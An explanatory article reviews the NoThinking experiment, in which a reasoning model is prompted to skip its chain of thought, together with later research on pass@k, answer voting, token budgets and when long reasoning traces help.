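# "Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking": The NoThinking Experiment and the Value of Long Chains of Thought

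## What NoThinking does and how it was tested

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before giving a solution. NoThinking is a way of prompting them to skip the chain of thought and start on the solution at once. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (April 2025), Wenjie Ma, Jingxuan He, Charlie Snell, Tyler Griggs, Sewon Min and Matei Zaharia tested whether such a model needs its long chain of thought to solve hard problems. They found that it often does not. When the model could generate only a limited number of tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write), it did as well or better without the long reasoning, especially when it produced many answers in parallel.

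### How a reasoning model builds its output

A reasoning model begins its output with a thinking block, which is text between an opening and a closing marker. In this block the model writes its thinking trace, which includes attempts, second thoughts, checks and restarts. After the closing marker, it writes the solution, a cleaner account for the user that ends with the final answer. In mathematics, the model usually puts the final answer in a box so that a program can find it.

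This layout comes from training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to produce one of the first open reasoning models. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. In the first version, R1-Zero, an attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another, of equal weight, for enclosing the reasoning between the markers. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Even so, outputs grew steadily to thousands of tokens, while accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

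Length and accuracy rose together during training, which suggested that longer traces improved accuracy, but this didn't show whether the finished model needs its trace on any given problem. Ma and colleagues set out to test whether it does.

DeepSeek made the main test model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *s1* that this was supervised fine-tuning only, so the model learned long reasoning by imitating example outputs, with no reinforcement learning of its own. In the scores they collect, it still solves 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, far more than the 26.7% solved by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary instruction-following model of the same size.

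### The dummy thinking block

A language model generates text one token at a time, and it will continue a reply that someone else has started just as it continues its own. In NoThinking, the experimenter writes the start of the assistant's reply, which consists of the marker that opens a thinking block, the sentence "Okay, I have finished thinking", and the marker that closes the block. The model then continues with a solution, because solutions follow closed thinking blocks in its training data. The method needs no further training and no worked examples in the prompt.

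DeepSeek warns in its model card that the R1 models sometimes answer certain queries with an empty thinking block on their own. This can hurt performance, so DeepSeek advises users to force each reply to begin with the opening marker. NoThinking deliberately induces the empty block that DeepSeek regarded as a fault. A month after the original paper, *AdaptThink* (2025) simplified the method by dropping the dummy sentence and forcing the closing marker as the model's first token. Some later models, such as Qwen3, have a built-in no-think mode, whereas NoThinking forces models that have no such setting to skip the trace.

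The two conditions differ in the user's message as well as in the block. In the paper's mathematics example, the Thinking message tells the model to "carefully think about the problem and reason step by step", while the NoThinking message asks for the answer "directly without any thinking process". The messages in the coding example differ in the same way. A gap in scores could therefore come partly from the wording of the request, and R1 is known to be sensitive to wording. Guo and colleagues report that putting worked examples in the prompt consistently made its results worse. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, argue more generally that an experiment of this kind always measures a whole inference system, including the prompt, the sampling method, the budget and the stopping rule, rather than the weights alone. On that view, the paper compares two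 systems that share their weights. The paper's theorem-proving example suggests that the block can suppress the trace by itself, because the model skips the thinking even though the NoThinking message doesn't ask it to.

### One problem answered both ways

Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem from AIME 2024. Two real numbers $x$ and $y$, both greater than 1, satisfy

$$\log_x(y^x) = \log_y(x^{4y}) = 10,$$

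and the task is to find $xy$. The exponents come down in front of the logarithms, which gives $x\log_x y = 10$ and $4y\log_y x = 10$. Since $\log_x y$ and $\log_y x$ are reciprocals, multiplying the two equations leaves $4xy = 100$, so $xy = 25$. This is the first solution on Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I Problems/Problem 2*, and it takes a few lines.

With NoThinking, the model wrote out the two equations, applied the reciprocal rule and reached 25, using 373 tokens. With Thinking, it used 6,099 tokens, about sixteen times as many, to reach the same answer.

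The model reaches 25 early in the long trace. It sets $a = \log_x y$, derives $x = 10/a$ and $y = 5a/2$, multiplies them, and writes "Wait, so is it that simple?" Most of the rest is checking. It substitutes the result back into the original equations and gets stuck, then tries $x = y = 5$, which fails. Next it solves $(10/a)^a = 5a/2$ by trial and error, finding $a \approx 6.524$. From this it computes $x \approx 1.533$ and $y \approx 16.31$, close to the values 1.535 and 16.291 given in Random Math's *problem 2*, and takes their product as confirmation that the answer is about 25.

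This doesn't check the answer, because the product of $10/a$ and $5a/2$ is 25 for every value of $a$, so even a badly wrong root would have given the same result. The search establishes only that suitable numbers exist, which was already given in the problem. The model multiplies the two original equations together and arrives at the short proof only at the very end.

Something similar happens in the paper's coding example, where the task is to decide whether a row of three cards lettered a, b and c can be put in order with at most one swap. In its 3,326-token output with thinking, the model finds a shortcut, counting the letters that are out of place. It miscounts "cba" as having three letters out of place, although the b is in the right position, then abandons the shortcut and tests every possible swap. The 256-token NoThinking answer uses the shortcut correctly. The theorem example took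 1,913 tokens with thinking and 163 with NoThinking. Because these examples were chosen for illustration, the experiment needed benchmarks to show how often a long trace is wasted and how often it rescues an answer that would otherwise have been wrong.

### Models, benchmarks and budgets

Ma and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions on the AIME problems only. Their baseline was Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model that answers without a thinking block. Comparing the two helps show whether NoThinking merely turns the reasoning model back into an ordinary one.

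| Benchmark | Content | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics, 30 problems each | The right whole number from 0 to 999 |
| AMC 2023 | Competition mathematics from an earlier round of the same contests | The right answer |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad-level problems | The right answer |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming tasks | A program that passes the tests |
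| MiniF2F | Olympiad-level theorems in formal notation | A proof that the Lean proof checker accepts |
| ProofNet | Undergraduate-level theorems in formal notation | A proof that the Lean proof checker accepts |

The AIME sets are small, so a lead of 3.3 percentage points means that one condition solved only one more problem than the other.

Without a token limit, Thinking uses far more tokens than NoThinking, so comparing their accuracy directly would mix the value of the trace with the value of extra computation. The paper reports that comparison, but its central one equalises the token budget, the cap on how many tokens the model may generate for one answer. The researchers first ran NoThinking and recorded its average token use, then ran Thinking with a cap slightly below that average. Whenever the model hit the cap before finishing, they closed its thinking block and appended "Final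 Answer:", or, for programming tasks, the mark that opens a code block, to make it answer immediately.

This is budget forcing, a technique from Muennighoff and colleagues. It can also lengthen a trace by suppressing the closing marker and adding "Wait" each time the model would otherwise stop, but Ma and colleagues used only the cap.

The procedure equalises average token use but treats the two conditions differently. A NoThinking answer can be short on an easy problem and long on a hard one, as long as the average stays the same, while a Thinking answer has the same ceiling on every problem. The ceilings ranged from 700 tokens on AMC 2023 to 4,000 on AIME, far below the 32,768 tokens that DeepSeek allowed for R1 outputs during training. Even the highest ceiling would have cut off the logarithm trace in the middle of its checks, although the model had already written down 25 by then. The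 budgeted comparison therefore sets complete short answers against long ones cut off partway. It is a fair test of which way of running this model gets more from few tokens, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would reason if it had been trained for a tight limit.

### Counting success over several attempts

The model's output varies from one run to the next, so the paper scores it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one problem, one draws $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

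$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If one of four answers is correct, pass@1 is $1 - 3/4 = 0.25$, and pass@2 is $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

At larger $k$, a model scores higher if its answers are more varied. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at $k = 4$ the first still scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.94. Luck adds little on AIME, where 64 random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right number about 6% of the time. A more serious limitation is that a user who receives 64 answers, one of them correct, gains nothing without a way to tell which one it is.

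### Parallel answers and how to choose among them

Parallel sampling means generating several independent answers at the same time and then selecting or combining them. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that using the extra tokens on one longer chain of thought instead would work better, because later steps can build on earlier ones. In their experiment, majority voting over as many as 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did not match s1-32B, the reasoning model they had fine-tuned from it. However, a single chain can recover from an early mistake only by noticing and repairing it, as Hariri and colleagues point out, while independent samples each start afresh. The s1 experiment also compared two different models, so the advantage could have come from the fine-tuning. NoThinking keeps the weights fixed, so it can begin to separate the effects of training from those of the reasoning trace.

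The best way to choose among parallel answers is with a verifier, a program that reliably checks whether an answer is correct. Lean does this for formal proofs. With a verifier, generating $k$ answers and keeping one that passes achieves exactly the pass@k score, so pass@k is the accuracy a user would get on MiniF2F and ProofNet.

Ordinary mathematics answers come without a verifier. The simplest substitute is majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer. Ma and colleagues also used a vote weighted by confidence, from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. Before each token a language model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are, on average, from being all equal:

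$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $p(j \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability of vocabulary entry $j$ at position $i$, given the question and the answer so far. The score is zero when all entries are equally likely and rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few candidates. Calculating it takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces these probabilities.

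Kang and colleagues found that on mathematics problems with clear final answers, picking the single most confident response did worse than a majority vote over the same number of samples. They instead rank the $N$ responses by self-certainty and give the response at rank $r$ a vote of $(N - r + 1)^p$. With $p = 0$ this is majority voting, since all votes are equal, and as $p$ grows it approaches picking the top-ranked response. Ma and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5. For example, if four responses, from most to least confident, answer 25, 30, 20 and 20, their votes are 2, 1.73, 1.41 and 1, and 20 wins with 2.41. At $p = 2$ the votes would be 16, 9, 4 and 1, and 25 would win.

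Voting only works when answers can be matched automatically. Two correct programs rarely have identical text, so on LiveCodeBench the researchers used the most confident response instead, a weaker method than voting.

"Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking" measures speed as latency, the number of tokens in the longest of the parallel answers, averaged over problems. If four answers to a problem have 300, 400, 500 and 1,200 tokens, the latency is 1,200 tokens and the total is 2,400. Latency represents the user's waiting time, assuming the hardware can generate all the answers in parallel. Total tokens are a closer measure of computing cost, and sampling many short answers can easily reduce latency while increasing the total.

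## What the original experiment found

### Without a token limit

With no cap on length, the value of the thinking trace depended on the kind of task. On the two theorem-proving benchmarks, MiniF2F and ProofNet, Ma and colleagues found that NoThinking matched Thinking at every value of $k$ up to 32 while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. Both benchmarks were difficult. OpenAI's o1 reached only 30% on MiniF2F in the same evaluation, and every method scored low on ProofNet. Ma and colleagues leave open why the trace made so little difference on these benchmarks.

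NoThinking trailed on the other five benchmarks at $k = 1$, though only slightly on AMC 2023. All the tested systems scored close together there, perhaps because the problems were too easy to distinguish them. The gap narrowed as $k$ grew. At the largest $k$ (64 on AIME and AMC, 16 on OlympiadBench and LiveCodeBench), the two modes were about level, and NoThinking had used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens. So for someone who wants one answer and doesn't mind waiting, the thinking trace still helped on most of these benchmarks.

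The 14-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern on AIME. The 7-billion-parameter model had not caught up even at $k = 64$. Ma and colleagues expected it to catch up with more samples but did not test this.

### With a similar number of tokens

Ma and colleagues then compared Thinking and NoThinking at equal token use on the five benchmarks where NoThinking had trailed. The most striking result was on AMC 2023 at about 700 tokens, where NoThinking scored 51.3% and Thinking 28.9%. Below roughly 3,000 tokens, NoThinking generally led at every $k$, by a margin that grew with $k$. At around 3,500 tokens, Thinking was better on a single answer, but NoThinking led from $k = 2$ onward.

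The AMC gap is unlikely to result from a lucky run. Computing pass@64 requires at least 64 answers per problem, and a pass@1 score taken from the same answers averages over all of them. The gap equals about nine of the benchmark's 40 problems.

LiveCodeBench was the exception. Thinking scored higher there at pass@1 even on a small token budget. Ma and colleagues suggest that skipping the thinking block saved few tokens on programming tasks, but this fits poorly with their report that NoThinking used at least 2.0 times fewer tokens on every benchmark. The 14-billion-parameter model was a partial exception, since NoThinking started behind on AIME and caught up only at larger $k$.

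The paper's abstract overstates the results by describing NoThinking as outperforming Thinking on seven datasets at equal token use. The comparison at equal token use covered only five datasets, and Thinking scored higher on one of them at pass@1. On the theorem-proving benchmarks, NoThinking was as accurate as Thinking and used fewer tokens.

### Parallel answers with a verifier

On the theorem-proving benchmarks, Ma and colleagues compared one uncapped Thinking answer per theorem with NoThinking at pass@k. Lean can check which of the k proofs are correct, so pass@k here is an accuracy the system can achieve in practice.

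| Benchmark | Mode | Accuracy (%) | Total tokens | Latency (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | Thinking | 34.84 | 743,956 | 7,767 |
| MiniF2F | NoThinking | 36.38 | 190,349 | 1,200 |
| ProofNet | Thinking | 5.52 | 604,507 | 10,178 |
| ProofNet | NoThinking | 6.90 | 145,921 | 1,413 |

NoThinking reached slightly higher accuracy with about a quarter of the tokens and about a seventh of the latency. The accuracy gains are too small to mean much, since the ProofNet gap would be fewer than three theorems in a set of 200. The savings in tokens and latency at roughly equal accuracy are the important result.

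The token saving is better supported than the latency saving. With one answer per theorem, latency should equal the average answer length, so total tokens divided by latency should equal the number of theorems. For Thinking on MiniF2F, this gives 96, but the standard test set has 244 theorems, and the score of 34.84% corresponds to solving 85 of 244. Averaged over 244 theorems, the total is about 3,050 tokens per answer, less than half the reported latency. The paper does not explain the difference.

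### Choosing an answer by vote

The main result for mathematics without a verifier is from OlympiadBench. NoThinking with parallel sampling and a confidence-weighted vote scored 55.79%, while a single uncapped Thinking answer scored 54.1% and took nine times as long.

This compares many answers with one, so it mixes the effect of skipping the trace with the effect of voting. The paper's appendix includes six closer comparisons, in which both modes sampled in parallel under the same cap. Each cell below gives the Thinking score, then the NoThinking score, in per cent.

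| Benchmark and cap | pass@k | Majority vote | Most confident answer | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 1,800 | 50.00 / 63.33 | 26.67 / 36.67 | 13.33 / 23.33 | 26.67 / 36.67 |
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | 73.33 / 77.30 | 43.33 / 46.67 | 40.00 / 20.00 | 46.67 / 50.00 |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | 40.00 / 53.73 | 30.00 / 33.33 | 30.00 / 20.00 | 30.00 / 33.33 |
| AIME 2025, 4,000 | 50.00 / 57.70 | 36.67 / 36.67 | 26.67 / 23.33 | 40.00 / 40.00 |
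| AMC 2023, 2,400 | 92.50 / 95.00 | 77.50 / 77.50 | 65.00 / 57.50 | 77.50 / 85.00 |
| OlympiadBench, 3,000 | 69.44 / 71.22 | 59.05 / 55.49 | 53.12 / 49.85 | 58.46 / 55.79 |

NoThinking has the higher pass@k in every row, but much of that lead disappears when a majority vote chooses the answer. On OlympiadBench, NoThinking then falls behind, scoring 55.49% to Thinking's 59.05%, although Ma and colleagues write that it did consistently better on this benchmark with or without parallel sampling. Thinking with a 3,000-token cap and a vote also beat both results in the headline comparison, and the cap would have shortened the wait. Voting can therefore give Thinking much of the benefit credited to NoThinking.

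Ma and colleagues' claim is partly defensible because they base it on accuracy plotted against actual token use, not against the cap. NoThinking often finishes before reaching the cap, whereas Thinking is more likely to reach it, so equal caps can leave Thinking with more tokens. But raising NoThinking's cap from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens increased its weighted-vote score by only 1.8 points, from 54.01% to 55.79%. Thinking reached the best accuracy, 59.05%, at the upper end of the tested range, and none of NoThinking's listed OlympiadBench scores matched it.

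NoThinking had a clear advantage at low token caps. With a 1,000-token cap and a weighted vote, it scored 49.55% on OlympiadBench, while Thinking scored 33.09% with an 800-token cap. The caps differ somewhat, but Thinking needed 2,000 tokens to reach 52.57%.

Picking the single most confident answer hurt NoThinking more than Thinking. With this method, NoThinking scored lower than Thinking in five of the six cases, and half as much on AIME 2024 at 3,500 tokens. This may help explain the weak parallel results on LiveCodeBench, where the researchers had to use that method.

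The selection experiments also leave out a strong competitor, uncapped Thinking with a vote. Ma and colleagues used low budgets because they were interested in efficiency and because very high caps often produced long, incoherent outputs. They therefore did not test which mode is more accurate when tokens are plentiful and voting is allowed.

### What one or two problems can do to a score

Several leads in the table come from a difference of only one problem. On AIME 2024 at 3,500 tokens, the scores of 50.00% and 46.67% correspond to 15 and 14 problems solved. The tie on AIME 2025 at 4,000 tokens is 12 problems each. On AMC 2023, NoThinking's weighted-vote score fell from 85.00% to 82.50% when its token cap rose from 2,400 to 3,000, but that is also a change of one problem and probably not evidence of any effect from the extra tokens.

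Chance can move scores on these benchmarks much further than that. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample tokens. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a larger relative of Ma and colleagues' model, scored from 30% to 70% in single runs on AIME 2025, according to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025). Voting over many answers should steady the scores, so these ranges overstate the noise in the table. Even so, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related family of training methods, treats a three-point gain from a single run as usually noise.

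Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, offer a way to put a number on the doubt. They begin by treating every success rate on a problem as equally likely and update on the observed answers. This gives each system an estimated mean accuracy $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the comparison rests on

$$z = \frac{|\mu - \mu'|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2}}.$$

A $z$ of 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that the ranking is right. With one voted answer per problem, a correct answer moves the estimate for that problem to 2/3 and a wrong one moves it to 1/3. Scores of 15 and 14 out of 30 therefore give means of 0.500 and 0.489, each with a standard deviation of 0.043. The resulting $z$ is about 0.18, which corresponds to about 57% confidence.

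The same calculation gives 68% confidence for NoThinking's three-problem lead on AMC 2023. OlympiadBench has 675 problems, by the count in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), so Thinking's majority-vote lead there is about 24 problems, which gives 82%. The method is cautious because one answer per problem provides little information, but it shows that this counterexample to NoThinking's superiority is not conclusive either. The low-budget gap on OlympiadBench, 49.55% against 33.09%, is conclusive, with confidence above 99.9%.

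Memorisation could also distort results on well-known benchmarks, because a model that recalls an answer doesn't need a reasoning trace. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. Ma and colleagues included AIME 2025 because it was probably too new to be in the training data. NoThinking's lead in pass@k at 3,500 tokens was larger on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, so memorisation is a poor explanation for it.

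### Why a high pass@k can mislead

On AIME 2025 at 3,500 tokens, NoThinking's pass@k of 53.73% means that about 16 problems had a correct answer among the samples, but the vote returned the correct answer for only 10. For Thinking, 12 problems had a correct answer among the samples, and the vote returned it for 9. NoThinking's lead shrank from about four problems to one because many of its correct answers appeared too rarely to win the vote.

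Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, show mathematically why this happens. Let $G(\tau)$ be the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least $\tau$ on each attempt. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

At $k = 1$ all levels of reliability count equally. As $k$ grows, the factor $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ shifts almost all the weight towards very low reliability. At $k = 64$, a problem that the model solves once in 20 attempts contributes 0.96, compared with 1 for a problem that it solves every time. At large $k$, the measure therefore depends mostly on how many problems a model can solve at least occasionally, and very little on how dependably it solves them.

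Dragoi and colleagues demonstrated the effect on probability problems whose test set had only 30 distinct answers. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reached a perfect pass@k with 8,192 attempts per problem. On a harder set, it outscored versions trained by reinforcement learning when $k$ was large, but it solved far fewer problems when at least 2.5% of the answers to each had to be right. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping $k$ between 2 and 32, since higher values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. Ma and colleagues used values of $k$ up to 64 on AIME and AMC.

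These objections do not undermine the theorem-proving results, because Lean checks the whole proof and a model cannot pass by guessing the final number. On the other mathematics benchmarks, pass@k is an upper limit on the accuracy that a method for selecting among the k answers could achieve.

### Are the answers more varied without the trace?

NoThinking's growing advantage at larger $k$ suggests that its samples might be more diverse. Ma and colleagues tested this by measuring the entropy of the final answers to each problem,

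$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of samples giving the $i$-th distinct answer. Entropy is zero when all samples agree and highest when they all differ. The table gives the mean over problems, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Benchmark | Token budget | Thinking | NoThinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1,800 | 3.66 (1.59) | 3.76 (1.42) |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | 3.03 (2.06) | 3.43 (1.37) |
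| AMC 2023 | 700 | 1.98 (1.66) | 1.45 (1.34) |
| AMC 2023 | 1,700 | 1.36 (1.52) | 1.34 (1.23) |
| OlympiadBench | 800 | 1.63 (1.12) | 1.48 (1.12) |
| OlympiadBench | 1,900 | 1.16 (1.13) | 1.42 (1.12) |

Each mode has the higher mean diversity in three of the six rows, so greater average diversity cannot explain NoThinking's advantage. Ma and colleagues point to the standard deviations, which are lower for NoThinking on AIME and AMC. They hypothesize that the diversity of NoThinking's answers is more even across problems, while Thinking gives nearly uniform answers to some problems and scattered answers to others. If so, additional samples would help NoThinking on more problems than they would help Thinking.

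The OlympiadBench rows give this idea almost no support. The standard deviations are 1.12 for both methods at the smaller budget, and 1.13 and 1.12 at the larger, yet NoThinking still had the higher pass@k. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a useful variety of approaches from a variety of wrong guesses, and a model that has to answer before it has finished reasoning may well guess. Ma and colleagues say that diversity does not fully explain the results.

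### Comparison with an ordinary model

Without a token limit, NoThinking scored far higher than Qwen-32B-Instruct on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and both theorem-proving benchmarks. The reasoning model could evidently use much of what it had learned without first writing a thinking trace.

On AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, however, the Instruct model also caught up with both modes as $k$ increased. This weakens the paper's suggestion that only NoThinking catches up at large $k$. On benchmarks where an ordinary model also catches up, the convergence is weak evidence about the value of the trace.

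The Instruct model and DeepSeek's reasoning model are separate fine-tunes of plain Qwen2.5-32B. Comparing them rules out the possibility that NoThinking simply returns the reasoning model to ordinary behaviour, but it can't isolate what DeepSeek's fine-tuning added.

The evidence supports narrower claims than the paper's title might suggest. For this model, skipping the trace gave much better mathematics answers on budgets of about 1,000 tokens or less, and equally good formal proofs with about a quarter of the tokens. NoThinking also had a higher pass@k under tight budgets, but a user without a verifier could get only part of that gain. The evidence does not support a general advantage over Thinking when both methods can use voting and the cap is 3,000 tokens or more.

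## Later tests of long traces against short and parallel answers

### Why a tight budget hurts a thinking model

Ma and colleagues found that skipping the trace gave better mathematics answers when tokens were scarce. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to truncation. The trace and the answer share one token budget, and a long trace can use it up before the model reaches a conclusion. They tested Qwen3-8B in its thinking and no-think modes on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems.

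With a cap of 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% without thinking and 18.0% with it. At 512 tokens, the scores were 93.1% and 56.9%. Thinking matched no-think mode only with a cap of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens on average and no-think mode used 153.

To see where the lost accuracy went, let $F(b)$ be the share of problems on which the trace finishes within a budget of $b$ tokens. Let $\alpha_c$ be the accuracy on those problems and $\alpha_t$ the accuracy on the problems where the cap cuts the trace off. Every problem belongs to one group or the other, so the overall accuracy is their weighted average:

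$$\text{accuracy}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + \big(1 - F(b)\big)\,\alpha_t.$$

At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the traces finished. Those were 99.0% accurate, and the rest were 31.8% accurate. The weighted average is $0.374 \times 99.0 + 0.626 \times 31.8 = 56.9$, which must match the measured score because all three numbers come from the same run. A better test is to predict the full results from a small sample. Nie and colleagues did this with 20 random samples of 50 problems, and the predictions missed the measured accuracies by about 3.5 points on average.

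The 99% covers only traces that finished, which tend to belong to easier problems, so it does not show what thinking would score if every trace could finish. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded by difficulty, the same model with a 2,048-token cap solved 81.4% of the easiest problems and 21.6% of the hardest, whose traces are longer. As the budget grows, more traces on harder problems finish, which probably lowers the accuracy among finished traces.

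The formula also shows how many traces must finish before thinking pays off. Setting its accuracy equal to the no-think accuracy $N$ and solving for $F$ gives

$$F = \frac{N - \alpha_t}{\alpha_c - \alpha_t}.$$

At 512 tokens, this is $(93.1 - 31.8)/(99.0 - 31.8) = 0.91$. So even if traces that finish later were as accurate as those that finish early, about 91% of the traces would have to finish, but only 37.4% did.

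The scoring here is harsher on thinking than in the 2025 experiment. Ma and colleagues forced the model to answer when it hit the cap, whereas Nie and colleagues searched the unfinished text for an answer and, if they found none, took the last number. In a separate check on GSM8K, Nie and colleagues gave the model a 256-token piece of trace in no-think mode and allowed it another 256 tokens to answer. Accuracy rose from 18.0% to 67.6%, so room for an answer matters a great deal, but it was still below the 87.0% the model scored in the same check without any trace.

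The figures from Nie and colleagues suggest that the penalty depends more on the model series than on model size, although they conclude that it grows with size. They base that conclusion on a 27-billion-parameter model that scored only 18.4% with thinking at 512 tokens. That model is from the Qwen3.5 series, while their 8-billion-parameter model is from the earlier Qwen3 series. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model did just as badly, at 15.5%, and Qwen3-32B, which they tested on 120 problems, scored 60.0%, close to the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The newer series seems to write longer traces at every size. Even 4,096 tokens was a tight budget for the 27-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, where it scored 87.5% with thinking and 98.0% in no-think mode.

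The point where thinking catches up also depends on the task. Across five non-mathematical tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, it was between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens overall, but about 512 for evaluating Boolean expressions and above 2,048 for judging what caused an event.

### A separate budget for the answer

If the trace uses up the tokens needed for the answer, one remedy is to give the answer a separate token budget. Nie and colleagues tried this on MATH-500 with a three-step procedure. The model first attempts the problem in no-think mode, and the procedure accepts any answer that finishes within 512 tokens. Otherwise, the model thinks for up to 4,096 tokens. If the trace is cut off at that limit, the model answers from the partial trace in no-think mode, with a separate budget.

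This scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for ordinary thinking at 4,096 tokens. The difference is within the margin of error, since the 95% confidence interval for the higher score runs from 70.0% to 77.7%. The procedure also benefits from the initial no-think attempt, which ordinary thinking doesn't have. A cleaner comparison keeps that attempt and removes only the separate answer budget:

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Shared budget (%) | Separate answer budget (%) |
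|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 55.0 | 67.2 |
| 4,096 | 71.8 | 74.0 |

The gain shrinks at the larger budget because fewer traces are unfinished. At the smaller budget, the gain is large and statistically reliable, but it only brings the model back to about the level of plain no-think mode, which scored 68.4%.

Still, the unfinished traces on these problems contained useful work. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues looked at 106 problems that the model had failed to finish in 512 tokens without thinking, and on which its trace was then cut off at 1,024 tokens. When the trace and the answer shared a budget, the model solved 10.4% of them. When it had 256 more tokens to answer from the unfinished trace, it solved 35.8%. It probably couldn't have solved many of them in 256 tokens from scratch, since it hadn't finished them in 512.

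A majority vote over five no-think answers, each capped at 1,024 tokens, scored 76.6% and used 2,685 tokens per problem. An improved version of the split-budget procedure, which allowed more tokens for the answer and retried when no clear answer appeared, scored 78.8% with 2,645 tokens, a difference that could be chance. The vote did better when at least three of the five short answers agreed, with 88.9% correct against 83.1% for the split-budget procedure. On the other 85 problems, the split-budget procedure did better, with 57.6% correct against 16.5%. Using the vote where the short answers agreed and the split-budget procedure elsewhere raised the score to 83.6%, at 3,499 tokens per problem.

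### When each step needs the one before

Those 85 problems suggest that some tasks need a long chain of thought, no matter how many short answers the model generates. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) constructed a task for which this is partly provable. The model receives a list of connections between numbered points, in random order, along with a starting point and two possible destinations. Exactly one destination is reachable from the start, and the model has to say which, so a random guess is right half the time.

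To solve the task, one finds the start in the list, reads off its neighbours, looks those up in turn, and continues until a destination appears. Each point on the route has to be found before the next can be looked up. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of successive steps before it writes a token. Each token it writes becomes part of the next input, which allows further steps. A longer chain of thought therefore permits a longer sequence of dependent steps, while running more chains in parallel does not.

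Mirtaheri and colleagues prove a version of this for transformers. A single chain can solve every case if its length can grow as a fixed power of the graph's size. If chains stay the same length for every graph size, a majority vote over them does barely better than guessing on some cases, even when the number of chains grows as a fixed power of the graph's size. Voting only adds a counting step at the end. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory that circuits with a fixed number of layers can't solve connectivity problems of this kind. It also doesn't cover chains of intermediate length, and a NoThinking solution can get longer as the problem grows.

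For longer chains, they prove results only in a simplified model, where an algorithm learns about the graph by looking up the neighbours of one point at a time. Each lookup stands for a step in a chain of thought. If the graph is two separate paths of 20 points each, 19 lookups are always enough to find the answer, but an algorithm limited to nine is right exactly half the time, so taking a vote among its answers does not improve accuracy.

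The exponential gap in the paper's subtitle comes from a graph with $d$ junctions in a row, each connected to the next by a short route of length $l$ and a long one of length $2l$. An algorithm that explores outwards from the start almost always succeeds with slightly more than $2ld$ questions. With slightly fewer than $1.5ld$, it does little better than guess, and the number of attempts needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with $d$. One chain about a third longer therefore replaces exponentially many shorter ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that real transformers are bound by the rules of this simplified model, and they support this assumption with experiments.

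They trained small four-layer transformers on graphs with junctions and dead ends. One model learned from records of a full search, including wrong turns, and another from shortest paths only. On the deepest graphs, the search model always found a valid route and the shortest-path model never did. The shortest-path model could not identify which branch was short and had not learned to recover from a wrong turn. Its success rate followed the odds of guessing correctly at every junction, 1 in 48 at depth 3 and 1 in 768 at depth 5. At depth 5, it would need about 530 samples for an even chance of producing a valid route, plus a checker to identify it.

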